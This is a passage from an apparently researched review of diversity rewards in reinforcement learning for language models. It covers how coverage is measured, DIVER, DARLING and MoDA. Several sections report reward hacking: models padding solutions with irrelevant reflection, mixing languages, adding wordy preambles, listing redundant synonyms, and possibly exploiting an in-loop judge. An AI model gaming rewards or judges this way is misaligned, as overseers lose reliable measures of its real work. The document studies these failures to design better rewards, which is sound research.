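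The researchers next checked whether two published diversity rewards, DQO and DIVER, preserve strategies. DQO rewards distance between embeddings, while DIVER rewards different wording or different equations in correct answers. The researchers trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on MATH for 100 steps, testing DIVER's two scores separately.

Their measure is *coverage*, the number of approaches one would expect to find among 16 correct solutions drawn at random. If a model has produced M correct solutions to a problem, and nᵢ of them use approach i, then

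coverage = sum over all approaches of 1 − choose(M − nᵢ, 16) / choose(M, 16)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. Each term is the probability that the 16 solutions include that approach. For example, if 32 of 64 solutions use one approach and 32 use another, coverage is almost exactly 2. If the split is 60 to 4, it is 1.69, because about three in ten draws would miss the rarer approach. Fixing the number of correct solutions also stops an accurate model from scoring higher merely because it has more of them.

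The table gives coverage on 150 problems and accuracy on OlympiadBench in per cent.

| Training | 3B coverage | 7B coverage | 3B Pass@1 | 7B Pass@1 | 3B Pass@32 | 7B Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 1.956 | 15.19 | 19.10 | 60.30 | 66.52 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.761 | 27.81 | 37.08 | 64.44 | 71.70 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.508 | 26.48 | 31.86 | 63.85 | 66.20 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.519 | 1.524 | 28.22 | 38.36 | 65.93 | 72.19 |
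| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.573 | 29.31 | 39.42 | 66.67 | 71.11 |

Every trained model covered fewer solution strategies than the original model of its size. At 3 billion parameters, models trained with DQO and the equation version of DIVER covered slightly more than those trained with plain GRPO. At 7 billion, models trained with any of the three diversity rewards covered fewer than those trained with GRPO. DIVER was still more accurate than GRPO on single attempts at both sizes, so it can be useful without preserving strategies.

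Further runs with the smaller model show how reliable these differences are. The "three runs" column gives the mean and standard deviation across three random seeds.

| Training, 3B model | First run, GPT-5.2 judge | Three runs, GPT-5.2 judge | First run, Claude judge | 200 steps, GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | – | 2.129 | – |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 1.791 | 1.450 |
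| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 1.766 | 1.587 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.519 | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 1.756 | 1.453 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.753 ± 0.124 | 1.712 | – |

The fall from the original model is reliable, since it is more than four standard deviations for every method and both judges found it. The evidence for the small leads over GRPO is weak. DQO's lead disappeared over three runs, the equation version's shrank to half of GRPO's standard deviation, and the Claude judge placed GRPO above all three diversity methods. DQO did keep more approaches after 200 steps, but it was also much less accurate than GRPO by then (25.9% against 31.4%), so it may simply have moved less far from the original model.

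At 7 billion parameters, the diversity methods trail GRPO by about 0.2, roughly twice the typical variation between runs of the smaller model. This may mean that these rewards narrow the range of strategies further, but Lee and colleagues report only one run per method at that size.

The audit covers 150 problems for which every 3-billion-parameter model produced at least 16 correct solutions, so the results don't cover hard problems, where a second strategy would be most useful. The problems also come from the MATH training set, and the paper doesn't say that they were excluded from training. Narrowing could be greater on problems used in training.

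Lee and colleagues also do not make clear which quality reward they used with DQO. They discuss DQO among methods that check the final answer. In the original DQO experiments, combining it with such a check led the model to add irrelevant text, and Lee and colleagues do not report whether this happened again.

### Where DIVER's additional variety came from

DIVER's own scores rose between steps 25 and 100 even though the models were using fewer approaches. To explain this, Lee and colleagues divided pairs of solutions into those with the same approach and those with different approaches. If a is the share of pairs with the same approach, then

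textual diversity = a × (average distance, same approach) + (1 − a) × (average distance, different approaches)

The score can therefore rise because wording varies more between solutions with the same approach, because it varies more between solutions with different approaches, or because fewer pairs of solutions share an approach. More varied wording between solutions with the same approach accounted for 80.6% of the increase.

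The 80.6% figure shows that most of the gain didn't come from using more approaches, but it doesn't show that DIVER particularly encouraged rewording within an approach. If seven of eight solutions use one approach, 75% of the pairs have the same approach, and with 15 of 16 the share is 87.5%. If the model varied its wording equally everywhere, those pairs would contribute about the same percentage of the increase. The paper's text doesn't give the share of such pairs, so 80.6% can't be compared with it.

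The result for equations is clearer because it holds the mix of approaches fixed. The researchers compared sets of four solutions that all used one approach with sets of four split evenly between two approaches. Equational diversity rose sharply in the single-approach sets but stayed fairly steady in the mixed ones. The model had learned to write more varied equations for the same method, as one would expect from a reward that counts an equation with a renamed variable as new.

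### Rewarding the judge's clusters

Since the judge recognises strategies better than the common scores do, an obvious next step is to use it in the reward. Lee and colleagues tried this with the 3-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.2 would have been expensive to run throughout training, so they used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the *in-loop judge*, which clustered the correct responses in each group to set the reward. GPT-5.2 was the *held-out judge*, used only to measure the results.

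A correct response in a cluster of n responses earned a diversity reward by one of three formulas:

- Sqrt: 1/√n
- Sqrt with prior: √((1 + α)/(n + α)), with α = 2
- Linear: 1/n

The prior reduces the difference between small and large clusters, since eight responses are too few to show reliably which approaches are rare. The table shows the total reward, calculated from the formulas, when all eight responses are correct.

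| How the judge divides eight responses | Sqrt | Sqrt with prior | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one cluster | 2.83 | 4.38 | 1 |
| 7 + 1 | 3.65 | 5.04 | 2 |
| 4 + 4 | 4.00 | 5.66 | 2 |
| Eight separate clusters | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Linear pays for the number of approaches and ignores how evenly the model uses them. The other two pay more for an even split.

The researchers put each formula into DIVER in place of its wording or equation score. The next table gives the results.

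| Training, 3B model | Coverage, in-loop judge | Coverage, held-out judge | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 | 15.19 | 60.30 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 | 27.81 | 64.44 |
| Sqrt | 1.657 | 1.426 | 29.71 | 65.04 |
| Sqrt with prior | 1.786 | 1.499 | 29.43 | 64.30 |
| Linear | 1.708 | 1.492 | 29.53 | 66.22 |

As measured by the held-out judge, all three rewards for different strategies led to lower coverage than GRPO, which had no such reward. With Sqrt, coverage fell by 38% over training according to the held-out judge, but by only 18% according to the in-loop judge. The held-out judge counted more approaches than the in-loop judge in the original and GRPO models, but fewer in all three models trained on the in-loop judge's clusters. With Sqrt, this reversal appeared within the first few training steps that the researchers examined.

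### Did the model exploit the judge?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to satisfy the in-loop judge's preferences instead of using more approaches. The reward does allow this. Suppose all eight responses are correct and use the same method, but the judge mistakenly puts one in its own cluster because of unusual notation. That response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, as with other small bonuses in all-correct groups.

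Such mistakes could easily outnumber real discoveries. If the model used a second approach in 2% of its solutions, and the judge wrongly labeled another 5% as different, about seven in ten of the "different" labels would be wrong. That proportion would grow as real alternatives disappeared.

But the in-loop score fell from 2.031 in every run, whereas exploiting the judge would be expected to raise it. Compared with GRPO, the score was 0.05 lower with Sqrt, 0.08 higher with the prior and 0.01 higher with Linear. These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated GRPO runs under the other judge. If the model was exploiting the in-loop judge, doing so raised its score very little.

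*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) uses GRPO to train small models on GSM8K problems, rewarding solutions that a judge marks as right without access to the correct answer. As training continues, the judge accepts more and more answers, while accuracy on other problems stays flat or falls.

The judges' reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because which judge counts more approaches can change even when neither is used in training. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Claude for the original model, 2.302 against 2.129. For the model trained on DIVER's wording score, it counted fewer, 1.519 against 1.756. That difference of 0.237 is about as large as those in the judge-reward experiment, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.29.

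The reversal could also occur without any exploitation if the in-loop judge missed some real differences and invented a few others, because its invented clusters would remain as the real ones disappeared. The published figures allow a rough check. Between the original model and GRPO, the in-loop judge's count fell by 0.64 for every 1.00 drop in the held-out judge's count. At that rate, the in-loop judge would have counted 1.47 to 1.52 approaches in the three judge-trained models. It counted 1.66 to 1.79, an excess of 0.18 to 0.27. The same calculation for Claude and the three models trained with DQO or DIVER gives errors of up to 0.14 in either direction. The excess is larger than these errors and appears in all three judge-reward runs, so some exploitation is plausible, although the estimate extrapolates from only two points.

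The setup may also have contributed to the failure. DIVER normally caps its diversity score at 0.65, and Lee and colleagues do not say whether they kept the cap. If they did, Sqrt with prior would have given the same reward for every cluster of one to five responses, which would have removed most of its incentive. But Linear would have been much less affected, and it failed too. Lee and colleagues also do not report how often the in-loop judge agrees with people, so it may have been a poor judge before training began.

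Reading the responses would be the best way to check whether the model had learned to mislead the in-loop judge. If it had, the judge should separate some pairs of solutions that people consider the same. Lee and colleagues don't show any such pairs. Another test would be to swap the judges, which may be affordable. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 to score 150 problems, with up to 64 solutions each, through GPT-5.2's batch service. At that rate, judging every response in a 100-step run would cost roughly $75, although a live service would charge more.

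The evidence that the reward failed is stronger than the evidence for why it failed. All three formulas left held-out coverage more than two standard deviations below GRPO's three-run average. But they were all tested on one 3-billion-parameter model, and the researchers say that tests on larger models are needed to tell whether the failure is general. Nobody seems to have published a replication.

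### A reward for rare strategies with better results

Another group reports success with a similar idea. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare* (not the group behind DIVER), also had a language model cluster the responses to a problem by strategy. Their judge was larger than the model in training, for example 72 billion parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model. They then multiplied each response's ordinary GRPO advantage by

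1 / fᵅ

where f is the number of responses in its cluster and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect.

Unlike adding a bonus to the reward, multiplying the advantage has no effect when all eight responses are correct, because their advantages are all zero however the judge clusters them. A mistaken cluster therefore can't control the update on an easy problem, whereas it could in Lee and colleagues' experiment. But the method also does nothing to encourage variety on problems the model always solves.

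It also has an odd effect on wrong answers. Suppose α = 1 and the judge puts six of eight responses in one cluster and leaves the other two on their own. Only one response in the cluster is correct, and one of the two solitary responses is correct and the other wrong.

| Response | GRPO advantage | After multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the cluster of six | +1.73 | +0.29 |
| Correct, alone | +1.73 | +1.73 |
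| Wrong, in the cluster of six | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Wrong, alone | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The rare correct strategy keeps its full advantage, as intended. But a rare strategy that fails on its only attempt receives six times the penalty of a failed attempt at the common strategy, which could make the model less likely to use it again.

The method did better than plain GRPO when the model could make many attempts. Averaged over k from 1 to 64, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's Pass@k on AIME problems was 16.0% with the method, 11.6% with plain GRPO and 13.1% before training. Gains in physics and medicine were smaller. These scores depend on correct answers, so the model couldn't raise them by misleading the clustering judge.

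A higher Pass@32 doesn't establish that a model used more strategies. Two of Lee and colleagues' three judge-trained models had a higher Pass@32 than GRPO, even though the held-out judge found fewer approaches.

The researchers' more direct evidence comes from 20 AIME problems. They collected human solutions to each, merged those with the same core idea, and counted how many of these ideas appeared in each model's correct answers across 32 attempts. The trained model matched the original on 16 problems and covered more ideas on four. On one geometry problem, it found all five human approaches, while the original found two.

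This is encouraging, because Lee and colleagues' trained models all covered less than the originals. But the comparison gives each model the same number of attempts, not the same number of correct answers. A more accurate model produces more correct solutions, so it has more chances to show a second method. Higher accuracy could therefore explain some of the gain, especially on hard problems. Hu and colleagues also didn't compare the trained model's coverage with that of a model trained by plain GRPO, so their comparison doesn't show how much the reward for rarity added.

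A list of human solutions is probably harder to game than a judge's clusters, because rewording a known method doesn't add an item to the list. But a reward based only on the list would ignore valid methods missing from it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared four language models with human solutions from the Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community. Every model found fewer valid strategies than the human set contained, especially in geometry and number theory. The models also found valid strategies that the human set lacked, mainly in combinatorics and probability.

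### Methods without a strategy judge in the reward

Two other groups avoid asking a judge to set the reward. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, reward the model for spreading probability over correct responses. If π is the probability of a complete response and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their bonus is

− sum over all responses of r × π × log π

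This is an entropy bonus that counts only correct responses. Training pushes an unlikely correct response more strongly than a likely one, in proportion to −(1 + log π).

This push doesn't depend on strategy, so it also favours unusual phrasing and longer responses. If the average log-probability per token is −0.3, a correct response of 1,000 tokens gets a push of 299 and one of 2,000 tokens gets 599. Fu and colleagues use the raw sum of log-probabilities and note that normalising for length would define a different objective.

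Fu and colleagues nevertheless report that, on MATH problems both models solved, their model used more distinct strategies than one trained with GRPO. They compared the same number of correct answers from each model and repeated the training with three seeds. In Lee and colleagues' audit, by contrast, no diversity method reliably beat GRPO. The two studies' models differed because Fu and colleagues started from ones already trained to write long chains of reasoning, and nobody has scored both sets of models with the same judge.

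Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, instructed a model to use different strategies instead of rewarding it for doing so. They identified five general strategies by clustering a model's internal representations and wrote an instruction for each. When all of a model's first attempts at a problem failed, it reached a correct answer more often if told to use the best alternative strategy than if given the same number of extra attempts without instructions.

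Cui and colleagues' training method divides a fixed number of attempts between ordinary prompts and prompts that name a strategy, then trains the model to produce the successful solutions without the instruction. With this method, the model solved 26% of initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% with GRPO. Only correct answers earn a reward, so presenting one method as two doesn't increase it. However, some instructions lost their effect during training before the model used those strategies unprompted, so the researchers added a term to the training objective to keep the instructions working.

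## Open-ended writing, where no answer can be checked

The rewards for different strategies all depended on a rule that recognised correct solutions. A story, a piece of advice or an idea for an experiment has no final answer to check, so researchers cannot use such a rule to withhold the diversity reward from bad responses. They have to use a reward model's estimate of quality instead, which the model being trained can learn to exploit. Success is also harder to confirm. A mathematics model has improved if it solves more new problems, whatever its diversity score, but the quality and variety of stories are matters of judgment, and another model usually judges them.

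### Grouping responses by meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind R-Diverse) present a method called DARLING in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses. A small classifier compares them in pairs and labels each pair as having the same meaning or different meanings. A response's diversity is the share of the other seven responses labeled as different from it.

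In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a joke about programming, and two of the four responses rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three responses, so it scores 0.67. The remaining two jokes each differ from all three others, so they score 1.

The classifier learned from human judgments of 1,000 pairs of responses. It agreed with the annotators on only 78 of 100 further pairs, though GPT-4o agreed on fewer.

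### Multiplying quality by diversity

DARLING multiplies a response's diversity score by its score from a reward model. The table uses invented scores to show how this differs from adding the two.

| Response | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, unlike all the others | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Good, similar to most others | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Slightly less poor, unlike all the others | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.20 |

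The poor response in the top row gets a higher reward than the good one when quality and diversity are added, but a lower reward when they are multiplied. Multiplying still doesn't set a minimum quality. The response in the bottom row is a quarter as good as the one above it but gets a higher reward because it is five times as different.

The outcome also depends on where zero lies on the quality scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns which of two responses is better and by how much, so adding 1 to all its scores would not change its preferences. But it would change the products of quality and diversity, and the poor response in the top row would earn 1.10 and the good one 0.36. When quality is negative, multiplying by diversity favors the more common response. If two responses both have a quality of −1, one with a diversity of 1 earns −1 and one with a diversity of 0.2 earns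 −0.2. Li and colleagues do not say where zero lies on their scale.

In practice, adding the two scores instead of multiplying them made little difference. With both scores on the same scale, addition gave results close to DARLING's on variety and creative writing, and about two points worse on general instructions. DARLING uses multiplication partly because it needs no tuning of weights.

### What DARLING achieved

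The main experiments used Llama models and 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the model's response over a reference response. "Different meanings" is the average number of distinct responses per prompt on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many good answers.

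| Training | Win rate, general (AlpacaEval) | Win rate, creative writing (Arena-Hard) | Different meanings | Distinct 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| The same, without dividing by s | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| Quality × new 4-grams | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 | 96.0% |

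Training for quality alone removed more than half of the different meanings, yet the share of distinct 4-grams barely moved. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also found that in other models, variety of meaning fell while a word-based score stayed level or rose. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* reports nearly the reverse for models trained on preferences, whose sentence structure became less varied while their meaning did not. Part of the disagreement may arise because its main measure counts variety only among outputs above a quality threshold, so a model can score higher by producing more acceptable outputs.

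DARLING restored the lost variety of meaning. Li and colleagues claim that rewarding diversity also improves quality, but most of the improvement comes from removing the division by the standard deviation s from GRPO's formula. This change alone accounts for 7.0 of the 7.7 points by which DARLING beats ordinary GRPO in creative writing, and for 3.8 of the 6.4 points on AlpacaEval.

NoveltyBench's count of different meanings is not a fully independent check either, because its classifier, though separate from DARLING's, was trained on the same human annotations. A model that exploited a quirk in those annotations could score well with both classifiers.

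Some of the printed examples suggest one such quirk, in which the trained model gives different explanations for the same answer. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 53 all four times before training. After training with DARLING, it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, each time with a different explanation. Three of the explanations mention a cryptographic random number generator, although nothing in the setup gave the model access to one. Another user asked for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from, with no reasoning. The trained model named the same shop in two of four responses and added several sentences of reasoning each time, with different reasons in each response.

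Li and colleagues present the varied explanations as a strength. But if the classifier counts added details as new information, a model can also add details to make a repeated answer count as new. The reward model may also give higher scores to longer answers, so a few examples can't show that the diversity reward caused the additions.

### Gaming the 4-gram reward

The fourth row of the results table comes from a version that replaced the classifier with a count of word sequences. It scored a response's diversity as the share of its 4-grams that appeared in no other response in the group. On open-ended prompts, this version matched DARLING's quality but produced far fewer different meanings. Li and colleagues report no gaming of the 4-gram score on these prompts.

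They did find gaming when they used the same reward to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. The model often wrote text in a different language or reflected on how difficult the problem was. In the paper's example, it gives a final answer of 8, then continues under new headings about the tough parts, what it learned and how it would rate the problem's difficulty.

Personal reflection added to a solution is almost certain to contain new 4-grams, meaning ones that appear in no other response. Suppose 40% of the 4-grams in a 300-token solution are new. Adding 300 tokens of reflection, all of it new, raises the share to about 70% and the reward from 0.40 to about 0.70.

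Multiplying by correctness acts as a correctness gate, so this run is direct evidence that a model can pad its responses despite such a gate. With DIVER, this was only a theoretical possibility. The run's average accuracy was 22.5%, slightly below GRPO's 23.4%, while DARLING with a classifier for mathematical solutions reached 26.9%. On open-ended prompts, the reward model scores the whole response, as it did in DQO's main experiments, so irrelevant additions probably increased the reward less.

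### A quality threshold for each prompt

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method that gives the diversity reward only to responses above a minimum quality. The title refers to a test in which the trained model answered "Name a shade of blue" 100 times and gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B.

During training, the model answers each prompt six times under six instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ. A user who wants a single ordinary answer leaves the role out.

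The threshold comes from the original model. Before training, it answers each prompt five times, and a reward model scores the answers. The minimum quality for that prompt is

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3, which is below the original model's average. A single bad sample can lower it further, to 0.4 if the scores are 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The threshold therefore excludes responses that are worse than nearly everything the original model wrote, but it does not require a good response.

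A response that passes earns a reward for its distance to the *nearest* of the other five:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity to the most similar response) / 2

Measuring each response's distance to the nearest other response avoids the weakness of average distance that Chen and colleagues described, in which a few tight clusters score well. Suppose the six responses consist of two unrelated ideas, each written three times. Every response still has an average distance of 0.3 from the others, compared with 0.5 if all six were unrelated, but its distance to the nearest response is 0. However, an excellent answer also earns nothing for diversity if another role gives the same one.

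The diversity term has a weight of 100 and the quality term a weight of 1. Above the threshold, distance probably affects the reward far more than quality does, so keeping responses useful depends mostly on the threshold.

### Penalties for particular tricks

MoDA also has three penalties, each aimed at a way of looking different without offering a different answer.

| Penalty | Trick it discourages | Did a model do this? |
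|---|---|---|
| Excess length, beyond 512 tokens | Adding text that changes the embedding or raises the quality score | Yes, by adding preambles |
| Wrong language | Giving a similar answer in another language | Yes, by mixing languages |
| Leaked formatting or role labels | Making similar answers look different with a layout or a label such as "Role 3" | No reported case |

The length penalty did not prevent padding. A model trained from GLM-4-9B learned to begin its answers with unnecessary phrases such as "As a model...", and a short answer with such a preamble stays well below 512 tokens. *Forty Shades of Blue* attributes the preambles to the reward model, which favours wordy responses, so the model was gaming the quality score and not necessarily the diversity score. When the researchers removed the preambles, its quality score on NoveltyBench rose from 2.74 to 3.30. The original GLM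 model had scored 4.14, so the preambles explain only about 40% of the decline.

Language mixing was a more serious problem. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that without the language penalty, quality drops because the model games the reward by mixing languages, though it gives no figures for such a run. The problem was severe with GLM-4-9B, and the researchers raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to either 10 or 100 (the paper gives both). The original weight looks too small. If a response in the wrong language loses 0.1, it can recover the loss by moving 0.001 farther from the nearest response.

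The penalty for formatting and role labels seems to have been a precaution. It appears in the reward formula, but not in the step-by-step description of the algorithm or the list of settings, so it may not have been active.

### What happens without the threshold

The next table compares MoDA with simpler rewards. Accuracy is the average percentage score on seven ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Embedding diversity is the average distance between responses to open-ended prompts from the Infinite-Chat dataset. A distance of 0 means the responses are identical, and 1 means they are unrelated.

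| Version | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 62.9 | – | 0.132 |
| Roles in the prompt, no training | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Quality + diversity, weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Quality + diversity, weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
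| Quality + diversity, weight 100 | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| MoDA | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

Training with the diversity reward alone made the responses to a prompt almost completely unrelated to one another, so they could hardly all have been answering the same question. Accuracy with roles fell to 10.7%. Adding a quality reward did not help when the weight on diversity was 10 or 100.

MoDA also used a weight of 100 and kept its accuracy at 71.6%, which is strong evidence for the threshold. The paper does not say whether the versions that add the two rewards kept the penalties, so the penalties may also have helped. A plain sum with a weight of 1 came fairly close to MoDA on both measures, which is consistent with the DARLING finding that adding the rewards can work if their scales are right.

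MoDA's diversity in this comparison is much lower than the 0.482 in the paper's main results. Training length might explain the difference, since the simpler versions trained for two passes through the data and the main model for four. But MoDA's accuracy without roles is 73.2% in both sets of results.

### Quality that the tests could miss

Infinite-Chat has no quality score, so *Forty Shades of Blue* uses benchmark accuracy without roles instead. This measure would not have revealed the failure of the diversity-only model, which scored 61.1% without roles but was nearly useless with them.

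The gap matters most for a second version of MoDA, in which the model reasons privately before it answers. This version's embedding diversity on Infinite-Chat reached 0.909, closer to the failed diversity-only run than to the version without reasoning. That score may reflect real variety, but the accuracy figure beside it doesn't measure the responses that produced it.

Three other tasks did score the varied responses themselves. Each cell gives the original model's figure and then MoDA's.

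| Task | Diversity, no reasoning | Quality, no reasoning | Diversity, with reasoning | Quality, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (creative prompts) | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 | 0.258 → 0.800 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | 0.144 → 0.547 | 4.03 → 3.80 | 0.164 → 0.875 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience (ideas for papers) | 0.155 → 0.176 | 4.25 → 3.96 | 0.136 → 0.194 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

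Quality fell in five of the six comparisons. The declines on PreScience are the least worrying, because its score measures resemblance to one real paper, which discourages variety. On HypoBench, GPT-4o-mini rated the hypotheses only slightly lower, which suggests that the model was not writing nonsense. The drop on NoveltyBench with reasoning is more worrying, because that score rewards several good ideas.

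The printed examples show both real variety and poor answers. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA named six different books, but one was a recent crime thriller, a doubtful choice for such a list. When asked for a random chess reply to White's opening move, one role gave another move for White.

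*Forty Shades of Blue* also tested DARLING on Qwen3-8B. With DARLING's own training prompts, embedding diversity on Infinite-Chat rose only from 0.132 to 0.185. But the comparison with MoDA is not neutral, because the researchers tested every method with the numbered roles in the prompt, a format used to train MoDA but not DARLING.

### Stories with different subjects and the same structure

Two stories can differ in every way that these scores measure and still have the same structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined the *emotional arc* of creative writing (how the feeling of a story changes from beginning to end) and the type of opening. Both became less varied during training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity.

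For example, one story might be about a widowed baker and another about a stranded astronaut, but both might open with the weather and move from grief to acceptance. A classifier that compares meaning would probably label them as different, and their embeddings would be far apart, so both could earn a high diversity reward under either DARLING or MoDA.

The workshop paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the quality reward. Suppose a reward model gives stories that end in acceptance a score of 0.6 and equally good stories with bleak endings 0.5. If all the stories differ equally in subject, DARLING's multiplication preserves that advantage, and training favours acceptance in group after group. Under MoDA, the preference should matter less among stories above the threshold, because quality has little weight there, but a strong preference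 could keep bleak stories below the threshold. In both cases, the model would be gaming the quality score, and the diversity score would not reflect the loss of bleak endings.

It is unclear how far this applies to the two methods. The workshop paper appeared before *Forty Shades of Blue*, so it can't have tested MoDA, and its abstract does not name the methods it did test or give the size of the narrowing. Li and colleagues report that DARLING's stories did especially well when Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated them on originality and avoiding clichés. But Claude rated each story separately, so stories that all scored high on originality could still share one emotional arc.

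## Why a diversity score is cheap to raise

Every diversity score depends on a rule about which differences count, and it is usually easier for a model to produce a difference that counts than to produce a new idea. For example, if a score compares the subjects of stories, a story about a widowed baker and one about a stranded astronaut can score as different even when they follow the same emotional arc. The way GRPO compares responses can turn even a tiny reward for such a difference into a strong training signal.

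### Two kinds of error

A diversity score sorts text into *cells*, each holding passages or responses that the score treats as the same, and counts the occupied cells. A cell might be one 10-gram, one equation or one of a judge's clusters. Scores based on embeddings have no sharp boundaries between cells, so they measure how far the texts spread out, but the same errors still occur as a matter of degree.

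A diversity score can wrongly split one idea over several cells, as DIVER's equation score does when one solution calls the unknown x and another calls it y. It can also count cells that contain no idea, as the distinct-state count does with random digits. The television in the maze gave agents this kind of meaningless novelty.

A diversity score can also count different ideas as one. For example, a score that counts distinct final answers counts two methods that reach the same result only once. This understates the real variety, but a model can't use it to raise its score.

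Nonsense and reworded copies need different defences. Checking the answer removes much of the reward for nonsense, but a reworded copy of a correct solution still passes. Converting text to a standard form, for example by sorting the terms of a sum, merges some reworded copies but doesn't test whether the text is relevant. Even when Lee and colleagues had a language model sort solutions by strategy, a second judge found fewer strategies than after plain GRPO.

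### What a new cell costs

If a worked idea takes about 250 tokens, a response limited to 1,000 tokens can hold about four ideas but up to 991 different 10-grams.

| How the model uses 1,000 tokens | Ideas | Distinct 10-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Four ideas, with no repeated text | 4 | 991 |
| Four ideas, each restating the same 50-token summary of the problem | 4 | 868 |
| One idea and 750 tokens of noise | 1 | 991 |
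| Noise only | 0 | 991 |

In this invented example, adding one more idea takes 250 tokens and some mathematical insight, while adding one more 10-gram takes a single token. The useful response in the second row also scores lower than pure noise.

Training can reinforce only what the model already writes at least occasionally, so the frequency of a change matters as well as the number of tokens it takes. An unfamiliar method that the model tries in 1% of its responses appears in about 8% of groups of eight responses, while a change of notation that it makes in 20% of its responses appears in 83% of groups. The unfamiliar method also has to work, and if it succeeds half the time, only 4% of groups contain a correct example. New notation rarely spoils a solution, so training has many more chances to reinforce it.

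### How normalisation magnifies a small bonus

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the weight of a diversity reward cancels out when nothing else separates the responses. Suppose four responses are all wrong and earn only small diversity rewards:

| Diversity reward | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | −1.34 |
| 0.004 | −0.45 |
| 0.006 | +0.45 |
| 0.008 | +1.34 |

The average is 0.005 and the standard deviation is about 0.0022. Bonuses a thousand times smaller would give the same advantages.

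If the two responses with the larger bonuses were correct and earned an extra reward of 1, the four advantages would be −1.002, −0.998, +0.998 and +1.002. The bonus would then hardly affect the advantages, so someone who checked its weight only on groups like this would conclude that it was harmless.

Adding 1 to all four rewards does not change the advantages in the table. A correctness gate therefore removes the problem when every answer in a group is wrong, but not when every answer is correct.

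This matters more as the model improves. If every problem is equally hard and the responses are independent, a group of four answers will be all correct or all wrong 12.5% of the time at 50% accuracy, 66% at 90% accuracy, and 96% at 99% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, nearly all of these groups have four correct answers.

Dropping the division, or capping the bonus as MERCI does, would stop a small bonus from controlling these groups, but it would also weaken the incentive to look for a second method on problems the model already solves.

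### Repetition that costs nothing

Even when a score counts synonyms as one item, a model may have no reason to avoid listing them. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to watch a video and list the emotions of the person in it, with no fixed vocabulary. People chose the target set of emotions, and the reward depended on how much of that set the model covered, so it wasn't strictly a diversity reward. With this reward, the model began to write long lists of redundant emotion words.

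The program first merges synonyms and different forms of a word. It then sorts the results into broader groups using *emotion wheels*, which are diagrams that place shades of emotion under headings. *Precision*, P, is the share of the model's groups that the annotators also chose, and *recall*, R, is the share of the annotators' groups that the model found. The accuracy reward is

2PR / (P + R)

averaged over five wheels. The next table gives the reward for a single wheel when the annotators chose "happy" and "surprised".

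| The model's list | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| happy, joyful, cheerful, delighted | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| happy, astonished | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| happy, sad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The synonyms in the second list neither raise nor lower the reward. Lian and colleagues say the lists grow long because such repetition isn't penalized and because more words give more chances of a match. A word from an unrelated group can lower the reward. In this example, adding one to "happy" raises the reward on average only if it has more than a one in three chance of being right. A near-synonym is safer because it may belong to a group that the annotators chose, and if it doesn't, it often leaves the reward unchanged.

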